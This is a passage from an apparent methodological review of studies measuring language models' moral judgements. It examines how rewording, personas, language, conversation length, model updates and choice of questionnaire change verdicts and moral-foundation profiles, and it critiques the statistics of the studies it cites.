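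Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. One found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, but they can have agreed on at most one of those posts, so small changes were evidently hard to spot.

The table gives the flip rates as percentages, next to each model's noise floor.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
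|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 |

### Surface edits and the noise floor

On average, surface edits flipped fewer verdicts than the noise floor, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models are robust to them. However, the two figures count different things. A post adds to the noise floor if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip means that a single run differs from the majority. If a model gives its usual verdict 90 per cent of the time and one alternative otherwise, three runs will not all agree 27 per cent of the time, but a fresh run will differ from their majority only 12 per cent of the time.

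If a model wavers between two verdicts, the flip rate expected from repetition alone is between a third and two thirds of the noise floor. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, well below the 7.3 per cent that flipped after surface edits. Claude's 7.1 per cent is also clearly above its expected range of 2.1 to 4.1 per cent, and Qwen's 7.6 per cent is slightly above its range of 3.3 to 6.5. Only DeepSeek's flip rate is within the range expected from repetition alone. Surface edits therefore changed some verdicts, though not many and in no consistent direction.

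Some of the edits may not have been trivial. In a post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight.

Longer irrelevant text can have larger effects, at least in small models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. In the clear scenarios of the MoralChoice survey, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 per cent less likely to follow a moral rule. Neutral and pleasant stories also made it less likely to do so, so much of the drop came from the extra text itself, whatever its mood. The stories averaged 941 characters, while questions in one of the other test sets averaged 57. GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four tested, mostly showed no significant shift.

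### What other people think

Persuasion cues flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts, about three percentage points more than surface edits did, so many of these flips would probably have followed any small edit. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random flips would not consistently favour one side. When the narrator reported that other people disapproved, verdicts shifted 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator, the largest effect of any cue.

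The models blamed narrators who insisted on their innocence slightly more often, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he was wrong, three of the four models blamed no one. When Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the two versions as factually identical, though they acknowledge in general that such changes in verdict may be reasonable responses to new information. A man who wonders whether he overstepped is behaving differently from one who is sure he did not, and a human reader might well judge them differently.

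### Who tells the story and what the model has to decide

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3 per cent of verdicts, and they infer that models treat narrative perspective as morally significant. That figure is an average of two versions. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts, but first-person versions flipped 21.3 per cent even though the original posts were already in the first person. Most of the effect therefore appeared without any change of perspective, which suggests another explanation.

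Both versions also changed the labels and instructions. The original prompt named the Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", and offered the forum's own verdicts with their definitions. The new prompts dropped the forum and used plain labels such as "At_Fault". Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so some models may have answered a slightly different question. To isolate the effect of perspective, a researcher would have to change only the narration.

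A similar problem led to a mistaken comparison of models. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning that it more often accepted one death to prevent several. They used two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o3.

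The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", described the dilemma in full, and asked whether the act was morally permissible. Each model answered each version 100 times. The table shows the percentage of "Yes" answers for four of the eight combinations of model and dilemma, with the average added.

| Model and dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Described in full | "Permissible" | Average |
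|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 25 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 | 32 |
| o3, footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 | 16 |

GPT-4o's low figure on the original trolley prompt was mostly due to refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69 per cent of its replies. Its clear answers were split about evenly between "Yes" and "No". On the last two versions, all four models answered "Yes" at least 94 per cent of the time, so the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the trolley problem disappeared. Some of the difference remained on the footbridge dilemma. When it was described in full, o3 and o3-mini often answered in favour of pushing, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did.

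Himmelreich treats the reformulations as equivalent, but asking whether an act is permissible is different from asking whether someone should do it. GPT-4o mini's answers to the footbridge problem could express a coherent view, that pushing is permissible but not advisable. They could also be a quirk, since the same model kept answering "Yes" to the trolley problem after Himmelreich reversed what "Yes" and "No" meant.

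### Flips in ambiguous cases

A change in wording is more likely to flip a verdict when the model was already close to a different one. For each post, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the flip rate with the normalized entropy of the verdicts from identical runs, which measures how varied those verdicts were. In all four models, verdicts flipped more often on posts with higher entropy. The correlations range from 0.23 to 0.49 in the paper's detailed results, but from 0.37 to 0.71 in its abstract.

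Rewrites most often flipped verdicts that blamed no one (54.0 per cent) or everyone (50.6 per cent), followed by those against the narrator (29.8 per cent) and those against the other party (8.9 per cent). This order is plausible, but the figures do not fit the overall flip rate of 12.4 per cent. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6 per cent of the total, so even if all the others had flipped at only 29.8 per cent, the overall rate would have been about 18 per cent.

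In 58 per cent of flips, the model cleared a narrator it had blamed or blamed one it had cleared, rather than just redistributing blame. The proportion was 28 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 78 per cent for Qwen, so models with similar flip rates can differ greatly in how much their flips would matter to someone asking for advice.

### Does the answer format matter most?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the protocol, the procedure for asking. The standard protocol had the model give a verdict before an explanation. One alternative reversed this order, and another moved the instructions to the system prompt, separate text that developers use to tell a model how to behave. The third gave the model the post without instructions, so it replied with free-form advice.

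Across models, verdicts on 100 unaltered posts differed between the standard and explanation-first protocols in 22.8 per cent of cases on average, and between the standard and system-prompt protocols in 22.5 per cent. The explanation-first and system-prompt verdicts differed from each other in 28.0 per cent of cases. Verdicts given as free-form advice differed from those under the structured protocols in 51 to 55 per cent. Individual models varied widely. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude's, although each of these two figures comes from just 100 posts and could be off by several points.

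In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, switching from the standard protocol to either structured one flipped slightly fewer verdicts than the point-of-view rewrites did, even before allowing for how they chose the posts. For the structured protocols, then, the figures do not support their conclusion that protocol choices "dominate all other factors".

That allowance is substantial because the protocol sample contained 1,200 texts split equally among the four main verdicts, according to GPT-4.1's first run. Only a quarter of them had the stable verdict against the other party, compared with 55.6 per cent in the full data. Given the flip rates above for each verdict, an equal mix would average 36 per cent, while the full data would average between 18 and 29 per cent, depending on how the remaining verdicts divide. If protocol flips follow the same pattern, the 22.8 per cent for explanation-first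 prompts would fall to between 12 and 18 per cent in the full data, which is more than for surface edits and less than for point of view. The fairest test would be to calculate the flip rates for all the rewrites on the same 1,200 texts.

The version that moved the instructions to the system prompt also shortened the definitions of the verdicts. For example, it left out the statement that "Nobody needs to be held accountable" when no one is to blame.

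The disagreement with free-form advice is harder to interpret, because it also depends on the model that sorted the advice into verdicts. On 59 validation answers, this classifier agreed with one human rater 47.5 per cent of the time and with the other 55.9 per cent, less often than the raters agreed with each other. It found no verdict in 40 per cent of answers, compared with 15 to 19 per cent for the humans. The validation set was chosen to include many ambiguous answers, so the classifier probably did better on the rest, but its mistakes must account for some of the changes in verdict.

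Models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of standard replies but only 9.2 per cent of free-form ones. The classifier was much more reliable at deciding whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so people probably get gentler treatment when they ask for advice without requesting a verdict. The difference may be in what the replies include, since giving practical advice without assigning blame does not necessarily mean the model's judgement has changed.

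Across all the protocol changes, 1,715 verdicts flipped to clearing the narrator and 395 flipped to blaming the narrator, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret as a bias towards exoneration. The sample probably exaggerates this too, because it contained an unusually high share of posts in which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, so more verdicts could flip towards clearing them. In the full data, where most verdicts had cleared the narrator, the rewrites produced more flips towards blame (5,426) than away from it (3,283).

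### Reasoning before the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether reasoning before answering makes verdicts more consistent by giving the 1,200 texts to reasoning models under the three structured protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three on 67.8 per cent of texts without extended thinking and 69.2 per cent with it. DeepSeek V3 was consistent on 58.6 per cent, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, on 61.3 per cent. The difference was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 58.9 per cent, and o3-mini, at 78.4 per cent, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

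Models were least consistent when they re-examined their conclusions most often. Their verdicts matched on 37.9 per cent of texts when they did so under all three protocols, compared with 76.2 per cent when they never did. The difficulty of the conflicts probably explains this gap, rather than the re-examination itself, because difficult conflicts are more likely to prompt re-examination and to have several plausible verdicts.

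In Himmelreich's trolley tests, by contrast, o3-mini and o3 answered "Yes" at least 86 per cent of the time on every version, while GPT-4o's rate ranged from 14 to 100 per cent. The difference may reflect how readily the models refuse to answer. The trolley problem is also much more familiar than a stranger's quarrel over tea.

### Two models compared with one model asked twice

Pairs of models in the Reddit study disagreed on 22.7 to 36.6 per cent of the original posts. Judging by the noise floors, two runs of the same model would disagree on only about 3 to 9 per cent, so the models do judge these conflicts differently.

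Most of that advantage disappears when the prompt changes. Presenting the post from a different point of view changed 17 to 30 per cent of a model's verdicts, almost as many as switching to a different model did. A researcher who tested one model with Reddit's labels and another with plain labels could not tell whether the model or the labels had produced the result.

This comparison concerns individual verdicts, and a moral profile could still be stable if rewriting affected all models alike. After the rewrites, however, GPT-4.1 moved towards blaming the other party and DeepSeek towards blaming everyone, and such differences between models can distort a profile. Agreement between models still rose slightly, by 0.6 percentage points on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not estimate variance components or score the verdicts by moral foundation, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

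### What balancing and averaging can fix

Researchers can counter a model's preference for answers in one position by asking every question with the answers in both orders. Shaw and colleagues did this with MoralChoice and averaged the probability of each action over the two orders. If a model chooses an action with probability 0.8 when it is listed first and 0.6 when it is listed second, averaging gives 0.7 and cancels out the advantage of being listed first.

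Oh and Demberg instead balanced the order across dilemmas, so that each group came first about half the time. This requires half as many calls and prevents a model's habit of favouring one position from looking like a general preference for, say, young people. It does not correct the answer to any single dilemma.

Averaging over both orders fully removes the effect of position only if position adds as much in one order as it subtracts in the other, which becomes impossible when the probability of choosing an action is near 0 or 1. Suppose two models would each choose an action 88 per cent of the time if position had no influence. In a standard logistic model, a mild preference for the first option could give 95 per cent when the action comes first and 73 per cent when it comes second, averaging 84. A strong preference could give 99 and 27 per cent, averaging 63. The second model would look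 much less committed to the action, although the two differ only in how much position affects them. Reporting the gap between the two orders alongside the average would reveal the problem.

Averaging over several wordings reduces the error due to any one of them, provided that they are all versions of the same question. In Himmelreich's data, GPT-4o almost always said "Yes" to two of the four trolley prompts and mostly declined to give a clear answer to the other two. Its average of 57 per cent "Yes" could be mistaken for indecision. GPT-4o mini's average of 25 per cent on the footbridge mixes advice with judgements of permissibility, so it measures neither. Researchers should average only over equivalent wordings and report results for different questions separately.

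An average can also stay the same while many of the verdicts behind it change. Surface edits flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts on the Reddit posts, but flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A profile based on all 2,939 posts would hardly have changed, which is what a researcher comparing models needs. But someone asking about a single quarrel could have received a different verdict because of an extra sentence about the weather.

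## How assigned roles, language, conversation and model updates change a profile

Rewording questions can flip individual answers, but the profile changes only slightly if the flips cancel out. An assigned role, another language, a long conversation or a model update can shift all the answers in the same direction, so the profile may change.

### The default profile and the range

A model's default profile is the one it gives when the prompt contains the questionnaire but assigns no role. Its range is the set of profiles it can express when the prompt tells it to answer as, for example, a devout grandmother or a libertarian student. A model can have a wide range and a stable default, because it may answer exactly as before once the role is removed.

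Unrelated text in a prompt, such as a page of dialogue from a novel, contains no instruction to change moral judgements. If adding it changes the loyalty score by more than the score varies between repeated runs, the supposed default applies only to prompts with no other text. It would then be a poor guide to how the model answers in ordinary use, where there is nearly always other text.

### Fifty unrelated dialogues

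In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested both the models' default moral profiles and how far those profiles could shift. They used DaVinci2, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, both long since superseded. To test the defaults, they drew 50 dialogues at random from a collection of books, placed each one ahead of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the prompt, and scored the answers.

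DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less than DaVinci2's. The researchers call the profiles relatively consistent, but they show the variation only in a plot, without giving numbers, so it is hard to compare this variation with the differences between models.

Their appendix shows the effect of a different irrelevant detail, the sample answer in the prompt. It rated the moral relevance of "The sky is blue", and the researchers varied that rating. Since the temperature was 0, the sample rating probably caused most of the variation in the answers. On the first ten questions, DaVinci2's answers had standard deviations of 0.45 to 1.17 on a six-point scale. DaVinci3, a later version, always gave the same answer on five of the ten but had standard deviations above 1.1 on three others. The published profiles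 don't show this variation, because they use only the most common answer to each question.

Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was liberal, moderate or conservative. They measured its distance from groups of people by adding up the differences on the five moral foundations. The prompt "You are politically liberal" reduced its distance from liberals in an online sample from 4.03 points to 2.53. "You are politically conservative" increased its distance from conservatives from 1.23 to 2.44, mostly because the model scored low on fairness in that role.

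Steering also changed how much DaVinci2 offered in a charity task. It offered an average of $145 after "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", $88 after "You do not like to cause harm", and $93 with no steering sentence. But the sentence about self-sacrifice could have raised donations directly, so these results don't show that the moral profile caused the difference.

Later studies of context have mostly measured personal values instead of moral foundations. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that changing the context shifted the values GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed more than people's values shifted over eight years of early adulthood or a military tour in Afghanistan. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) tests whether a model playing a role expresses the same values across conversation topics and lengths. The closest recent test of models without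 an assigned role is by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant stories changed small models' moral choices but mostly did not change GPT-4.1's. Nobody seems to have repeated the 50-dialogue test on current models.

### Political personas and random ones

Münker (2024), in *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment*, asked whether the model, the persona or the moral foundation most affects the variance of the answers. Seven open models, including Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 72B, answered the Questionnaire 50 times with no persona and 50 times each as a liberal, a moderate and a conservative, for a total of 1,400 completed questionnaires.

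Münker ranks the model first, then the foundation, then the persona, from these averages:

| Grouped by | Lowest variance | Highest variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.030 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.425 (Qwen 72B) |
| Persona | 0.150 (none) | 0.372 (moderate) |
| Foundation | 0.731 (fairness) | 1.438 (sanctity) |

The table doesn't support that order. Foundation ranks first by the gap between the lowest and highest values but last by their ratio. The foundation figures also average about four times those of the other two groups, which makes the groups hard to compare directly. One model, Qwen, accounts for much of the persona effect. Without it, the variance for the moderate persona falls to 0.25, about the same as for the conservative persona.

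The model and persona figures measure how much answers varied over 50 repeats. A persona that consistently raised every sanctity answer from 1 to 4 would therefore add nothing to them. Measuring how far each factor shifts the profile would require the variance components described earlier.

Münker measured how far the models' answers were from those of human groups, which is more informative about the range of answers they can give. The liberal persona moved six of the seven models closer to liberals in the online sample, but the conservative persona moved five of the seven further from conservatives. DaVinci2 had earlier moved away from conservatives in the same way, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues later found similar exaggeration when models played conservative characters. These models can clearly change their answers when asked to adopt a persona, but they often exaggerate the views of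 the group they are imitating.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) separated the two kinds of variation. They gave 15 models 100 personas and asked each Questionnaire item ten times per persona, at a temperature of 0.1. For each model, they calculated the typical standard deviations between identical runs and between personas. The table shows six of the models.

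| Model | Between identical runs | Between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Even in the least repeatable model, personas changed the answers more than twice as much as repetition did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable, but its answers changed about as much between personas as Grok 4's, so repeatability and sensitivity to personas are separate properties. At a higher temperature, the values in the first column would be considerably larger.

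Variation between runs was similar among models from the same developer. Costa and colleagues infer that the later stages of training determine this variation, and that the initial training on text determines how much personas change the answers. They did not vary either stage of training, so both inferences are conjectures.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

If a model judges a family quarrel differently in Chinese and in English, the translation may have changed the story, the model may understand one language less well, or it may apply different standards. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the story separately from the language of the model's written reasoning. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones in all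 four combinations of English and Chinese.

On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning language changed how often a model blamed the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for switching the language of the story. Most models were more lenient when everything was in Chinese. The researchers repeated the experiment using Google Translate instead of language models for the translations. The reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story language, so the choice of translator is unlikely to explain the difference.

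But the story's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as the reasoning language did on the Reddit dilemmas, and clearly more on the Chinese ones for several models. Story-language flips probably went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while reasoning-language flips leaned towards leniency. Random variation or small changes in translation would produce flips in both directions. Each model judged each version only once, at temperature 0, so nobody knows how many of the flips would have appeared if it had judged the same version twice.

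The reasoning-language effect may also be partly a role effect, because the prompt used to make a model reason in Chinese included the line "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

Li and colleagues then estimated how strongly each foundation's presence in a story predicted a model's verdict. The models' overall severity changed between conditions, but the ranking of these weights stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. With seven weights (they split authority into family and society), swapping three neighbouring pairs in a ranking gives a correlation of about 0.88. All the correlations will be high if every model mainly blames people who cause harm. Rankings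 that matched better within a model across languages than between models in one language would be stronger evidence that a model has its own profile.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent weights across six languages. The paper's current version covers 13 open models, some as recent as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In translated dilemmas, words associated with care made models more likely to permit an act in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish. Words associated with loyalty had a strong positive effect in Hindi and a negative one in English. The researchers identified these words with a translated English dictionary, so uneven translation of the dictionary could account for some of the differences.

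They also used a set of dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. The models' agreement with the majority, on a scale up to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Labels borrowed from English speakers therefore can't explain the lower scores in Arabic and Hindi. But a model that understands Hindi poorly would also score low, so the result doesn't show that the models hold different values in Hindi.

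Questionnaire results also seem to conflict on the effect of language. According to Farid and colleagues, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared eight languages and found that moral profiles depended on the language used. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports that questionnaire scores in different languages are highly correlated. Both can be right if changing the language raises or lowers the scores but mostly keeps their order.

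### What happens as a conversation goes on

Models tend to stop following assigned roles as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one study in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and another in which they eventually returned to their default behaviour. One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is processing. When a model stops answering as a conservative and returns to its usual ratings, its default profile has remained stable even though the role did not last.

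How much fading researchers find depends on how they measure it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulates societies of characters with assigned values. By a strict criterion, it reports drift in 1.9 per cent of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma 4 E4B. It compares each character's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two, so the comparison understates any later change.

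Conversation can also change the values expressed by a model that has no assigned role. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of personal values, models expressed their values strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, as the user's messages influenced them. A questionnaire that sends each item as a separate request measures only the first turn. If moral judgements behave like these values, published profiles are more pronounced than what a user sees later in a conversation. However, that user has also been arguing a position, so the shift is a response to relevant text, unlike a shift after a random page of a novel.

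### Six chat products in five hours

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (January 2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4, Grok 3 and Mistral through their public chat windows. Using clean accounts, they pasted in 90 moral foundations vignettes in five different orders and collected 2,700 ratings within five hours. They report a temperature of 0, although public chat windows normally have no such setting.

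The intraclass correlation between the five rounds ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. The researchers also report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, at 0.84 to 0.94. In this design, alpha is the intraclass correlation recalculated for the average of the five rounds, so it isn't separate evidence.

Reliability was high for sanctity (0.60 to 0.90) and low for loyalty (from 0.57 for Claude down to 0.05 for Gemini). These coefficients measure how consistently a model ranks the vignettes within a foundation. If a model rates nearly every disloyal act 1, its coefficient will be low because small random changes can reorder the vignettes, but its average loyalty score may barely move. The low coefficients are therefore more a reason to doubt individual loyalty verdicts than to doubt the profile.

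All six products rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude. Some of this gap may come from the acts themselves, because the researchers did not subtract human ratings. They also found significant differences between the products' profiles, but their test treated the five ratings of each vignette as separate observations, which overstates the evidence.

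Oliver and colleagues describe the profiles as mostly stable within and across models. A five-hour period is long enough to detect random variation and the effect of question order, but probably too short to detect the effect of a model update. They also acknowledge the limit that chat products put hidden instructions before the user's text. If a provider adds "avoid harsh judgements" to those instructions overnight, the next day's ratings will fall, and the model will look unstable although it hasn't changed. A model will also look unstable if the provider replaces it with a new one under the same product name.

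### Differences between successive versions

The table shows how much each average score changed between successive model versions, on the Questionnaire's scale of 0 to 5. It uses the scores that Costa and colleagues collected without personas, but they did not compare the versions themselves.

| Versions | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.1 | −0.07 | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.72 | −1.20 |
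| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −0.17 | +0.27 | −0.84 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.41 | −0.86 | −1.95 |

These changes alter the profile, since authority and sanctity scores fell much more than care and fairness scores did. The changes are also large, as each newer version scored lower on sanctity than its predecessor by more than 0.79, the standard deviation across all 15 models.

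Random variation between runs can't explain the changes. If DeepSeek's answers vary as much without a persona as with one, the difference between its two sanctity scores has a standard error of only about 0.05. It is less certain that the two versions would differ as much on other questions about sanctity. The paper attributes its published errors to variation between repeated runs, but one of them is 1.00, which ten runs on this scale cannot produce. The errors more likely reflect differences between the six questions. If so, the DeepSeek drop of 1.20 has a standard error of roughly 0.56 as an estimate for sanctity questions in general, or less if both versions rate the same questions as most relevant.

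Three pairs from two developers are weak evidence of a general direction, though they fit the trend Kirgis reported across model generations. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also concludes that expressed values change between versions, and *Value Drifts* (2025) shows that the later stages of training can substantially shift a model's stance on topics such as abortion. If a newer version has a different profile, the old profile no longer describes the product, but this doesn't mean that the old version's profile was unstable.

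### Telling an update from noise

To separate the two, a researcher has to measure four targets side by side for a few months: a fixed, dated version of a model; its dated successor; the product name, which the provider can point at any version; and an open model on the researcher's own computer, which nobody else can alter. Every week, the researcher gives each target the same items in the same wordings, in random order, with no assigned role and several runs per item.

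The spread of scores within a week measures the variation between runs. Changes in one dated version from week to week, beyond what that spread predicts, show how much the service itself varies. The difference between the two dated versions in the same week measures the effect of the update. Suppose the older version scores 0.40 higher on loyalty on average over 12 weeks, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{12} = 0.03$, so the versions clearly differ on these items. The study has to start before the provider withdraws the older version, because both versions must be available at the same time.

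The other targets help to explain a sudden shift:

| What shifts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only the product name | A new model or new hidden instructions behind the name |
| Everything the provider runs, but not the local model | A change in the provider's service |
| Everything, including the local model | A change in the researcher's own software or prompts |

A public chat window can be a fifth target. If its profile changes but the profile measured by querying the product name directly, with no hidden instructions, stays the same, the provider has probably changed the chat product's instructions.

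The same design can test how much random dialogue shifts the model's default profile. In half of the sessions, the researcher would put a random book dialogue before each item, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, and compare the shift with the variation between runs and with the effect of the model update.

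## Whether different questionnaires give a model the same profile

A model can answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire the same way every month and in every wording, and still get a different profile from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Costa and colleagues used only the Questionnaire and Kirgis used only the Vignettes, so neither study shows whether a different instrument would give the same profiles.

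### Why two instruments can disagree

Half of the Questionnaire is about how relevant a consideration is, while the Vignettes are about how wrong an act is. A model may rate betrayal as highly relevant and still rate an employee's joke about his company as trivial. The two instruments also cover different kinds of loyalty. A model whose answers are wary of patriotism but harsh on people who let down their colleagues could score low on one and high on the other without being inconsistent.

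Many items also involve more than one foundation. The statement that men and women have different roles to play in society is an authority item in the Questionnaire, but a model could reject it on grounds of fairness. *MoVa* (2025) used a language model to label each item in the Questionnaire and two other instruments with the moral dimensions it involves. Every item received the label for its intended dimension, but several in each instrument also received others.

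Answering habits also make it harder to compare a model's profiles across instruments. A tendency to agree raises scores on the agreement half of the Questionnaire but has no obvious effect on the Vignettes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several such habits in yes-or-no verdicts, including preferences for a particular answer word and a particular printed position. These habits can be very regular, so they may make a model look consistent on any one instrument.

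In a variance components analysis, the instrument is one more facet. A study with a single instrument counts each model's particular reaction to that instrument as part of its profile. In the earlier invented example, 16 items, ten wordings and one run gave a generalisability coefficient of 0.66, with a profile variance of 0.04 and an error of 0.02. Suppose that half of the 0.04 exists only on the instrument the researcher happened to use. The coefficient across instruments is then

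$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02} \approx 0.33$$

which is also roughly the correlation to expect between the profiles from two different instruments. The researcher would have no sign of this, because a repeat with new items of the same type would still correlate at about 0.66 with the original.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on both instruments

In an early direct test on moral foundations, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude 2.1. Each model had 100 conversations that began with the Questionnaire and 100 that began with the Vignettes. Of these 200 conversations, 158 were usable for Claude, and the paper's figures imply either 182 or 189 for GPT-4. The study excluded Gemini Pro because only three of its conversations were usable, and Llama 2 because its wordy replies exceeded the length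 limit.

The researchers measured consistency within each instrument with Cronbach's alpha. It is high when respondents who rate one loyalty item above average also tend to rate the other loyalty items above average. These are the averages over the foundations:

| Respondent | Questionnaire | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Claude's alpha of 0.46 is more a sign of consistency than of inconsistency. Alpha depends on variation between respondents, and the respondents here are repeated runs of one model, which hardly varied. In the conversations that began with the Questionnaire, Claude gave each of the 30 items the same rating every time, and in the other order it did so for half of them.

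Nunes and colleagues used the five Questionnaire scores to predict the Vignettes ratings for each foundation. In the original human data, the scores explained between 17 and 38 per cent of the variance in the ratings. They explained between 1 and 6 per cent for GPT-4 and between 4 and 10 per cent for Claude. Five predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain about 3 per cent by chance in samples of this size, so GPT-4's results show almost no relationship between the two instruments.

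Claude's coefficients are a little stronger, but they don't pair each foundation with violations of that same foundation. Its sanctity score on the Questionnaire predicted its ratings of every type of violation, which suggests that some runs were harsher in general. GPT-4's loyalty score did predict its ratings of disloyal acts, but only two of GPT-4's 35 coefficients were significant, and one or two would be significant by chance.

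### Is this hypocrisy?

Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are moral hypocrites, by which they mean that the models' judgements of concrete cases conflict with the values they endorse in the abstract. One of their examples of hypocrisy is a person who calls fairness highly relevant but rates copying in an exam as not wrong at all.

Their regressions can't detect that kind of conflict. A perfectly principled model might rate betrayal as extremely relevant and disloyal acts as very wrong, apart from occasional random slips. Its slips on the Questionnaire would be unrelated to its slips on the Vignettes, so scores on one would explain none of the variance in the other, and the model would count as a hypocrite by the study's standard. The human figures come from comparing different people, who differ in how much they care about loyalty. A fair human equivalent would be one person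 who completed both instruments 200 times with no memory of earlier attempts.

The study does show, more narrowly, that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 mostly didn't adjust their judgements to match the ratings they had just given. They could have done so because both instruments were in the same conversation. A model that had rated loyalty unusually highly, for example, could then have judged disloyal acts more harshly.

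Even in people, scores on the two instruments are only loosely related. If the Questionnaire explains at most 38 per cent of the variance in human ratings, at least 62 per cent comes from something else. Some of that is measurement error, since two scores with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87 cannot correlate above about 0.80. The rest is presumably because holding a principle is different from judging how serious a breach of it is, a difference few would call hypocrisy.

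Nunes and colleagues also offer a less moralistic explanation, which seems better. Each instrument's items appear together in the training text, so a model may have learned which answers go together within each instrument without learning the concept that connects them. Testing this would require scores from both instruments for a few dozen models. After subtracting each model's overall severity, the researcher would check whether the models that weight loyalty most on the Questionnaire also do so on the Vignettes. *MoralBench* (2024) adapts the Questionnaire for language models and, as Kirgis notes, also draws on the Vignettes, but it uses them to measure how far models' answers are from people's.

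### Five ways to ask a model what it prefers

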